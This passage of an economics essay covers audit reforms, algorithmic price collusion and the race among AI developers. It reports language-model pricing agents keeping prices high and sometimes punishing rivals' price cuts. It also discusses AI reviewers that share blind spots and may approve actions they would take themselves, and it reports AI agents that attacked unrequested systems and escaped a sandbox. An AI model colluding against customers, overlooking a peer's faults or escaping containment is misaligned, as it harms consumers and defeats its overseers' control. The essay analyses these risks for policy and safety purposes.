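About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit is 30, and the average was about 190 at plants whose waste water was not treated again after leaving the site. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between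 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The reform mainly reduced water pollution. Its effect on air pollution was small and could be due to chance, although J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the trial, credits the reform with a 28% cut in air and water pollutants combined.

The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits would probably have changed nothing if the board had ignored the reports.

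Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, but their figures depend on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' costs.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial tested all four parts together, so it can't separate their effects. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution under the new system fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began.

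But the bonus was probably too small to work alone. The best and worst rates differed by 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit, and a plant facing closure could presumably have offered more. In Tirole's terms, the other parts mostly raised the cost of a side deal. A plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, and a repeat check could expose an auditor who took a bribe.

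The parts also depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in business, and without a decent fee, even an honest auditor could not have afforded the laboratory tests.

### What happened after the trial

Gujarat adopted only part of the system. The pollution board approved it in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, and introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice. In 2019, however, the board was still checking audit reports by reading them instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements, so it could spot suspicious reports but not plausible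 numbers that an auditor had made up.

The 80% fall in false reports comes from a trial with a component that Gujarat then left out, and neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives figures for the accuracy of audits since the statewide change. Duflo and colleagues warned that even the full system might weaken over time, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began colluding with the auditors.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but had changed nothing by 2019. Neither had outside auditors, and plants only had to certify their own compliance. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national audit rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's developer assigns. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules,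 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Auditors for Italian municipalities

Random assignment also seems to have worked in Italy, in a very different kind of audit. Italian mayors used to choose the accountants who oversaw their municipality's budget. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used the staggered dates to compare municipalities that had switched with those that had not yet.

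Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Both figures fell to about 1% or less. Municipalities repaid 9% more debt and increased their net surplus by 8%, without cutting spending. Most of the money came from property tax that they had previously left uncollected, which suggests that the old auditors had tolerated lax collection.

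These figures measure municipal finances, not whether auditors told the truth. But the reform consisted mainly of random assignment, with experience requirements for larger municipalities, so assigning auditors at random may help a good deal even without Gujarat's other measures.

The improvement lasted for the auditor's whole three-year term. The study can't measure it much beyond that, because every municipality had switched by 2015 and the accounting rules changed in 2016. In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

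A local auditor may understand a municipality's accounts better than an outsider but be less willing to object to them. In a later version of the study, Vannutelli reports that the reform helped most where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture, and that it helped more when the new auditor had more expertise.

### Bias without a bribe

Auditors of carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their emissions, still work for the developers whose projects they check. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study by Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese of 95 offset projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. They found that 64% of the active auditors approved by Verra, the largest offset registry, had validated at least one of these projects. An auditor with hundreds of sound validations and one bad one would count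 towards the 64%, so the figure is not an error rate, but it does suggest that the problem goes beyond a few rogue firms.

Giles and Coglianese blame unconscious bias as well as money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). An auditor who depends on a client may sincerely come to see things the client's way. Tirole's remedies are less useful against this bias, because there is no side deal to outbid or expose.

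### Which remedies suit AI reviewers

AI systems that review other AI systems can fail together without any financial incentive, because copies of the same model share errors and may accept actions they would take themselves.

Independent selection is still useful because a developer who picks the reviewer can try several and keep the most lenient, much as Gujarat's plants could shop for an auditor. Random assignment also makes it harder to prepare for a particular reviewer, but only if the pool contains different models rather than copies of one.

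Checks against ground truth matter even more for AI than they did in Gujarat. The accuracy score there was the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's, both taken with the same technology. If that technology had always read too low, the two readings would still have agreed and the auditor would have earned the top rate. Likewise, a second model with the first one's blind spots will confirm its mistakes. The check has to rest on something outside both models, such as whether a program works when run, or whether the reviewer notices a fault that people planted. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes such planted tests for human inspectors.

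Remedies that work through an auditor's income, such as a central fund or the threat of losing certification, may influence a company that sells AI reviews, but not the model itself, which has no income to protect. Developers can reward accuracy in training, much like Gujarat's bonus, but only where they can measure it. Rotation doesn't help if the replacement is a copy of the same model. A less closely related model is more likely to make different mistakes, but as with Italy's auditors, it may know too little to notice what is wrong.

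## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Economists call it tacit collusion when two petrol stations on the same road keep their prices high without a secret payment or even a conversation. Each station can see the other's sign, and each may decide against a price cut because it expects the other to cut its price too.

Suppose each station earns 10 a week when both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and earns 15 that week. The other then retaliates, and the price war leaves each with 6 a week from then on.

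Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a station cares about later weeks. Let *δ* be the value it places on a dollar of next week's profit, compared with a dollar now. Holding back for ever is worth

10 + 10*δ* + 10*δ*² + … = 10/(1 − *δ*),

and undercutting is worth

15 + 6*δ* + 6*δ*² + … = 15 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

A station does at least as well by holding back as by undercutting if *δ* is at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 6), or about 0.56. When *δ* is 0.5, it gets 20 from holding back and 21 from undercutting. When *δ* is 0.6, it gets 25 from holding back and 24 from undercutting.

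The other station also has to notice the cut. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the condition changes if a rival might miss it. If the chance of noticing is only one half, *δ* has to be at least 0.71. If the rival notices but takes two weeks to respond, the cheater earns 15 twice, and the minimum rises to about 0.75. Software that checks competitors' prices every few minutes makes cheating less attractive because a station using it is more likely to notice a cut and can respond sooner.

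Patience makes collusion possible, but two very patient stations may still compete hard. If each expects the other to charge a low price, neither gains by charging a high one.

### High prices that nobody enforces

High prices don't prove collusion. Suppose both stations add a large fixed markup to their costs and never look at each other's signs. Drivers pay as much as they would if the stations were colluding, but the high prices last only until one station tries a price cut, because the other would not respond and the station that cut its price would earn 15 every week.

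Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that are sustained by punishing price cuts enough to make them unprofitable. A new competitor or a better-informed manager can end high prices that result from a mistake, but collusion can survive both, so a regulator may have to make price cuts harder for rivals to detect or punish.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple software could learn to enforce high prices by itself. The two sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. Each seller chose from 15 prices, and a situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The program usually charged the price with the highest entry for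 the current situation, but sometimes tried one at random, which it did less often over time. After each period, it updated the entry it had just used.

Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing only its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92. After training, the programs earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would have brought them.

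Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let the other respond. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, and the first program lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The response enforced the high prices by making the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

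Programs priced close to the competitive level if they could not remember past prices, and so could not punish price cuts, or if they gave little weight to future profit. The extra profit also fell as the number of sellers rose, from 85% of the monopoly gain with two to 64% with three and 56% with four.

With mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle down, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much sooner, but few shops would put up with years of partly random pricing.

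### Petrol stations in Germany

A 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues suggests that pricing software has raised prices in a real market. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had merely helped stations judge demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained something too.

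This pattern fits collusion, but margins can't show how a station would have responded to a price cut. Lee also cites a study by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which prices rise for all sellers when one of them gets faster pricing technology. A slower seller has less reason to cut its price if it knows a faster one will immediately undercut it.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can arrive at high prices in far fewer than 850,000 periods. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each seller was instructed to maximise long-run profit and could see recent prices, its own sales and its own notes. The prompts did not suggest colluding or reveal that the competitor was also an AI model, but the sellers still settled on prices above the competitive level.

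How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on the wording of the prompt. Sellers told to avoid actions that "undermine profitability" earned combined profits close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower when the prompt reminded sellers that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Sellers with the first prompt also answered correctly when Fish and colleagues asked them about this, so the reminder seems to have changed what they considered when setting prices.

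Some of the sellers' notes mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced a seller's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The seller's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so such a plan can raise prices. However, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 version of their paper that their findings also hold with GPT-5.2. The effect was weaker with DeepSeek-V3.1. When Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gave that model the same prompts, 76% of runs with the first prompt ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% of runs with the second.

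How a company connects the model to its shop also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers of identical products, for which the competitive price is close to cost. Sellers that saw competitors' past prices and set a new price every period kept prices high. Those that received summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price.

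### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments used identical sellers, while real competitors may buy different software and have different goals. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers one feature at a time, using a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and ten runs per condition. They measured every price against the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47:

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
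|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

The results for patience and data agree with the theory, since a short-sighted seller gives little weight to a future price war and a seller without data can't see a rival's price cut. Unequal model sizes made almost no difference to the final price. The larger model tended to set a price and the smaller one to follow it, but the unequal pair took more than twice as long to settle as two large models did.

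The figures for three or more sellers understate the problem, because the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee puts the competitive price for four sellers at 1.33, so their price of 1.63 is 23% above it. The same calculation gives 46% for three sellers and 15% for five. Five sellers therefore did not restore full competition. Their prices never settled, though, and the five-seller figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest price on offer in the final period.

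The price of 2.00 with three sellers is what a monopolist owning all three would charge. It is also twice the cost of 1, and a model might choose such a round number without any strategy. Keppo and colleagues did not test how the sellers would respond to a forced price cut, so their results can't show which explanation is right. They argue that high prices harm customers regardless of the cause.

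Using models from different companies doesn't reliably make pricing more competitive. Lee filled four-seller markets with cheap models from four providers. Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, and four copies of Gemini captured 72%, compared with 24% for DeepSeek. The GPT sellers captured none of it, because they charged more than a monopolist would and lost customers. Mixed markets were no more competitive on average than uniform ones, and those containing Gemini tended to have higher profits. Gemini earned less than its Claude and DeepSeek competitors, which priced just below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so it enforced high prices weakly, if at all.

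### Forcing a seller to cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) adapted Calvano's forced price cut to language models, which don't always give the same answer twice. They copied a running market, including each seller's notes and the random numbers that would shape its next answers. In the copy, they forced one seller to cut its price for one period, then compared the other seller's prices in the two markets.

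Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced seller drops to 1.63. If the other seller then drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut and scores 1. A seller that maximises only this period's profit also matches part of the cut, scoring about 0.3 to 0.4. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was clearly stronger than that and the cut was unprofitable for the seller that made it.

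Q-learning sellers scored 1.3. Among nine set-ups with untrained language models, only GPT-5.2 punished the cheater. It matched a 10% price cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the other models seemed to rely on crude rules. Tran and Yu tested this by multiplying all costs and values by ten, as if the market had switched currency. A seller that understood the market would have multiplied its prices by ten too, but six of the seven set-ups they checked with their own prompt did not.

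These results weaken some of the earlier evidence for punishment. Fish and colleagues had found that sellers' prices tended to follow their competitors' previous prices. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to consider only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish anyone. Up to 16% of open models' responses also mentioned price wars or retaliation, but the models never retaliated. However, Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so the original GPT-4 sellers may have been different.

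### What training teaches

Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against three kinds of competitor. They then paired the trained model with a copy of itself and forced a 10% cut:

| Competitor in training | Price of the paired copies | Response to the cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | About 1.50 | None | Unclear |
| A seller that copied the model's last price | About 2.00 | None | Yes |
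| A seller that often cheated | About 2.00 | Matches it in full | No, in four of nine training runs |

The model learned to add about 0.50 to its cost when it competed against a copy of itself, and it kept adding the same amount when prices were ten times higher. It learned to avoid price cuts from competing against a seller that copied its last price, because that seller matched every cut. But that seller never cut first, so the model never practiced responding to a cut. Two such models charge high prices, but neither retaliates if the other cuts its price.

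The cheating seller undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half the periods. The model learned to match these cuts, and in four of nine training runs this was enough to enforce high prices between two copies of it, though nobody had trained it to collude. In the runs that Tran and Yu compare in detail, one pair enforced its prices and the other did not. Both pairs charged about 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an inspector could not have told them apart by prices and profits alone.

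Enforcement was also weak. At a price of 2.00, the copies were charging more than a monopolist would, so price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other copy matched them, while cuts of 20% were not.

A full price war would have deterred the cheating seller and earned the model more, but the model never learned to start one. In each training run, it tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model tries. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned the tactic but used it mostly in situations like those where they had forced it.

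### Learned collusion or an artefact

The agents in these experiments may keep prices high because they have learned that undercutting each other leads to punishment, or the high prices may be an artefact of how the agents learn or decide. Suppose a program tries a low price in a period when its competitor tries an even lower one. It earns little, lowers the value its table assigns to that price, and may rarely try it again. Two programs can drift to high prices this way without any threat of punishment.

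High prices suggest an artefact rather than collusion when sellers cannot profit from punishing price cuts. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which learning programs restricted output even more when they had no memory or concern for the future. Calvano's own programs priced nearly competitively under those conditions. With memory and concern for the future, they punished price cuts that the experimenters forced on a rival, which is good evidence for learned collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that Q-learning sellers also respond to booms, when undercutting is most profitable, much as collusion theory predicts.

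Prices can also depend on how the programs learn. Lee describes work by John Asker and colleagues in which prices depended on whether the programs also learned from the profits that other prices would have earned. Bichler and colleagues tested seven standard learning methods in pairs in a market for identical products. Of the 21 pairings that excluded one particular method, 20 had reached competitive prices after ten million periods. When both sellers used that method, their prices stayed near the maximum.

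Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) raise a different objection in *Artificial Collusion*. They accept that Q-learning can discover collusion, but argue that it takes too long to matter to a company and requires competitors to commit to the same algorithm. This is compatible with Calvano's results. The programs learn to punish in the simulation, but companies may never use them in a way that lets them learn this.

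For language models, most of the evidence so far suggests that high prices are an artefact, with GPT-5.2 as the main exception. Some of the prices look like mistakes. In Keppo's experiments, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. By my calculation from the market's demand formula, each would earn only about 7% more at that price than at the competitive price. But Tran and Yu tested mainly small open models, and none of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at noticing and punishing a price cut.

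### Traders who hold back

Learning agents can also collude in securities trading. If several traders know that a share is underpriced, each purchase pushes the price up, so they earn more together by buying less. Tran and Yu report that Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found two ways Q-learning traders can reach this outcome. When there is little random trading, a trader can detect a rival's large orders and punish the rival. When there is a lot, some large orders lose money by chance, and the programs stop placing large orders. In Tran and Yu's own simulation, Q-learning traders reduced their orders 86% as much as a cartel would have, but the others did not respond when one trader cheated, and cheating was profitable. The reduction disappeared when the programs also learned from orders they had not placed. None of the language-model traders punished cheating unless the prompt told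 them to.

### Instructions, penalties and new sellers

The simplest remedy is to tell a pricing agent not to collude, but the results vary by model. In Keppo's experiments, GPT-5-mini sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price without this instruction and 29% less than the competitive price with it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 sellers still tended to collude when their prompts forbade it. A company that profits from high prices also has little reason to add the instruction, and a regulator may not be able to check whether it has.

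In Garra's experiment, changing the sellers' incentives worked better than adding a warning to the prompt. The warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level, and adding a new seller at random pushed them below it.

Penalties also reduced collusion in markets where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a written ban made no reliable difference. But when a separate program watched the market and imposed penalties, the share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%.

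### Why courts look for an agreement

Competition law generally penalises agreements between competitors, but tacit collusion is largely legal. Two petrol stations may raise their prices on the same day because they have agreed to, because each is watching the other, or because oil has become more expensive. Prices alone rarely show which. A court can order companies to stop discussing prices, but it can hardly order them to ignore the prices their competitors post in public.

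*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that the law could tolerate this gap because people find it hard to collude without communicating, and tend to leave emails or messages behind when they do communicate. AI sellers may find it easier to collude without communicating, and may leave no such evidence. The opposing view is that a manager may lawfully observe a competitor's prices and respond to them, so a stricter rule for software would need some other justification.

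### The RealPage case

The best-known American case on pricing software concerned shared data, not software that had learned to collude. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords every day. ProPublica drew attention to it in a 2022 investigation, and the US Justice Department sued the company in 2024. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the department objects to RealPage's use of competitors' confidential information and to practices that aligned prices among competing landlords.

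RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the terms require the company to:

- stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents;
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old;
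- avoid modelling local price effects for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

RealPage also agreed to stop collecting such data through market surveys and to accept a monitor. The monitor's term is three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). North Carolina's own case against the company was still active when WSOC-TV reported the approval.

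Some landlords have settled too. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states $7 million and to stop using software that bases its recommendations on confidential data, Courthouse News reported. The court had issued a final judgment against another landlord, LivCor, by July 2026, according to *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026).

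The settlement makes it harder for landlords to track one another, which should make collusion harder to sustain. In Keppo's experiment, hiding one seller's past prices from the other made collusion harder to sustain. But the same terms would not have stopped the sellers in Calvano's or Fish's experiments, because those sellers used only their own records and public prices.

### Newer rules and proposals

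A 2025 California law makes it easier for customers to bring a collusion case to court without direct evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't make high prices illegal in themselves. Federal officials have also warned companies against blaming their software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, said in 2026, as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

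*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes going further and requiring AI agents to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Such tests would have to measure both prices and responses to a price cut. A test of prices alone would not distinguish between Tran and Yu's two high-priced pairs, only one of which enforced its prices. But a seller with an excessive fixed markup would pass if the test measured only enforcement, and its customers would still overpay.

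## The race among AI developers

If AI developers stopped trying to outpace one another, their customers would lose out, as drivers do when two petrol stations stop undercutting each other, but everyone else might be safer. Some developers say they would like to slow down but can't do it alone. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

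### How an arms race settles or runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, developed the standard equations for arms races in the years between the world wars. Let *x* be one country's arms spending and *y* its rival's. Richardson assumed that they change over time at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own spending restrains it. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

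Spending settles if *ab* is greater than *kl*, that is, if the burden outweighs the reaction. If the two countries are identical, each settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*). Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 1. Each country then settles at 10 when *k* is 0.4, and at 20 when *k* is 0.45. When *k* is 0.6, spending never settles. If both countries then start at 10 and adjust once a year, each adds 2 in the first year and 2.2 in the second, and spends about 42 after ten years.

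Richardson compared the equations with arms spending before the First World War. The combined total for France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase grew almost linearly with the total, as the equations predict for a runaway race, but there are only four data points. The equations also leave out foresight, and Richardson described them as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

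Applied to AI, the equations suggest that easy access to capital makes a runaway race more likely, because it lowers *a*. Revenue has the same effect, since a company that earns money from each new model can more easily pay for the next. But the equations only track spending, so they can't show whether a faster race is also more dangerous.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that danger as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

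If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, while losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B 0.5, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If A takes full precautions, its score is −0.2. B can beat that by setting its safety just below 0.7, which gives B an expected payoff of nearly 0.7, compared with 0.5 if it lets A win. To stay ahead, A has to lower its safety to 0.6, where B no longer gains from overtaking, and A then wins with a 40% risk of disaster.

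Both teams would prefer A to win with full precautions, because that would raise A's expected payoff from 0.6 to 1 and B's from 0.3 to 0.5. But B can't credibly promise to stay behind, so A would risk losing the race if it were that careful.

When capabilities are known, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leads by 0.3, so with an enmity of 0.5 its safety is 0.6. If the teams were complete enemies, with an enmity of 1, A's safety would be only 0.3. A narrower lead or a more bitter rivalry therefore makes the outcome more dangerous.

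### Why more teams and more knowledge can raise the risk

Suppose that the teams are complete enemies, that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. With two teams, each would win half the time without the cut, and the cut makes those wins slightly less valuable. The gain and the loss balance when safety is 0.5.

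With four teams, each wins only a quarter of the time, so a cut in safety reduces the value of fewer wins. It still raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. The teams therefore keep cutting until safety is 0.25. The table compares this with teams that know every capability:

| Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everybody knows all of them |
|---|---|---|
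| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing how they compare raises the risk here because the winner's safety then equals its lead, which averages only a third with two teams. Teams give up almost all their precautions if they discover they are nearly level, and uninformed teams can't discover this.

Learning about a rival can also lower the risk. When *e* is 0.5, two uninformed teams take full precautions. If each learns only its own capability, the risk rises to 56%. If both learn each other's too, it falls to 42%, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win. The risk is also lower when capability matters more than skipping precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, even two complete enemies take full precautions when they are uninformed, and run a 23% risk when they know each other's capabilities.

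The teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other afterwards. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. They race if the danger is low enough. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all favour slowing down together, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises another finding from the two-company model, that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

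The two models seem to conflict on secrecy because the companies have different options in each. If a company can only decide how much safety to sacrifice, learning that a rival is close may lead it to sacrifice more. But if it can also respond when a rival breaks an agreement, it needs to know what the rival is doing.

### What the developers can use up

AI developers share a safety margin, the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know how to control. Safety research rebuilds it over time and AI progress depletes it, much as the fish in a lake breed and are caught. The most advanced system determines how much is left, so one developer can use it up for everyone.

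Suppose the margin is 3 units, safety research adds 1 unit a month and the leading developer uses up 1.5 units a month. The margin then lasts six months. If the leader slows to 1 unit a month but a rival one unit behind continues at 1.5, the rival takes the lead after two months and uses up the margin six months later, so the margin lasts eight months instead of six. If both slow to 1 unit a month, the margin lasts indefinitely.

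AI developers also share the public's trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei urges every leading developer to act as if the incident had been its own, and notes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. People who hear about such an incident may come to distrust all AI companies, including those that weren't involved. A developer that takes a risk to release a model sooner therefore gets most of the benefit but bears only part of any resulting loss of trust.

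### Why it is not a contest for a fixed prize

Spending in a contest counts as waste in the dissipation rate, which would be misleading here because AI companies make products people use. Faster progress can bring better medicine as well as greater danger, and slowing down delays both. The race would be wasteful only to the extent that the companies spend more, or take more risks, than it is worth to get these benefits sooner.

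Developers may also bear part of the harm themselves, unlike high-speed traders, who pass much of their cost on to investors. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but perhaps not a strong enough one. In a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers can each play safe or unsafe throughout, and an accident wipes out the earnings of the developer that causes it. If both play safe, each earns 59. With an accident risk of 40%, a developer that switches to unsafe while its rival plays safe earns about 73 on average, so neither stays safe.

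At a risk of 70%, a safe developer that switched to being unsafe would earn only about 36, so two safe developers have no reason to change. Two unsafe developers have no reason to change either, because each earns about 20 and would earn only 5.4 by becoming safe alone. There is no safe equilibrium below a risk of about 52%, and safety becomes the only stable outcome above about 92%. These thresholds depend on the game's payoffs, but they illustrate how much danger a company may accept even when its own money is at stake.

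Safety research can also spread to rivals. In Armstrong's model, a team's precautions protect people only if that team wins. A published method that makes AI safer without slowing development would protect people whichever team wins. Its inventor gives up little by publishing it, unlike a trader who reveals a profitable pattern.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for profits, disregard for harm to others, and the desire to get ahead of rivals. A company with no competitors would have no rivals to get ahead of, but it could still be impatient and disregard harm to others. Reducing the number of developers might therefore help less than Armstrong's table suggests.

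### The case that competition makes AI safer

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases its case for competing on a "Race to the Top", in which a company at the frontier develops safety methods, publishes them and shows that a careful company can succeed commercially. Competitors then copy it because they want the same staff and customers. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few people do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

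In September 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The same day, Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, said his company would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei adds that careful developers can use their own systems to defend against AI that others build carelessly, which they could not do if they had left the field.

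The strongest objection to the Race to the Top is that recruits and customers can reward only the precautions they notice, and rivals will readily copy only those that barely slow them down. Giving an evaluator a desk in the office doesn't slow training much, but if a company postpones a new model, a competitor can take the lead. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, although being ahead speeds up the whole field.

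Without Anthropic, its rivals might have moved just as fast and published less safety research, so the world would not necessarily be safer. But competition is probably better at spreading precautions that take little time or money than at protecting those that take a lot.

### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers nevertheless slowed down in 2026 without waiting for the others. According to Fortune, OpenAI announced in September that it was pausing training for a second time, after its AI agents again escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

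The September pause contradicts the simplest idea of a race, in which nobody stops. It fits better with Armstrong's model, where a leader can take precautions as long as it keeps its lead. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since another escape could have driven away customers and led to regulation.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, was meant to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and did not follow an accident. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

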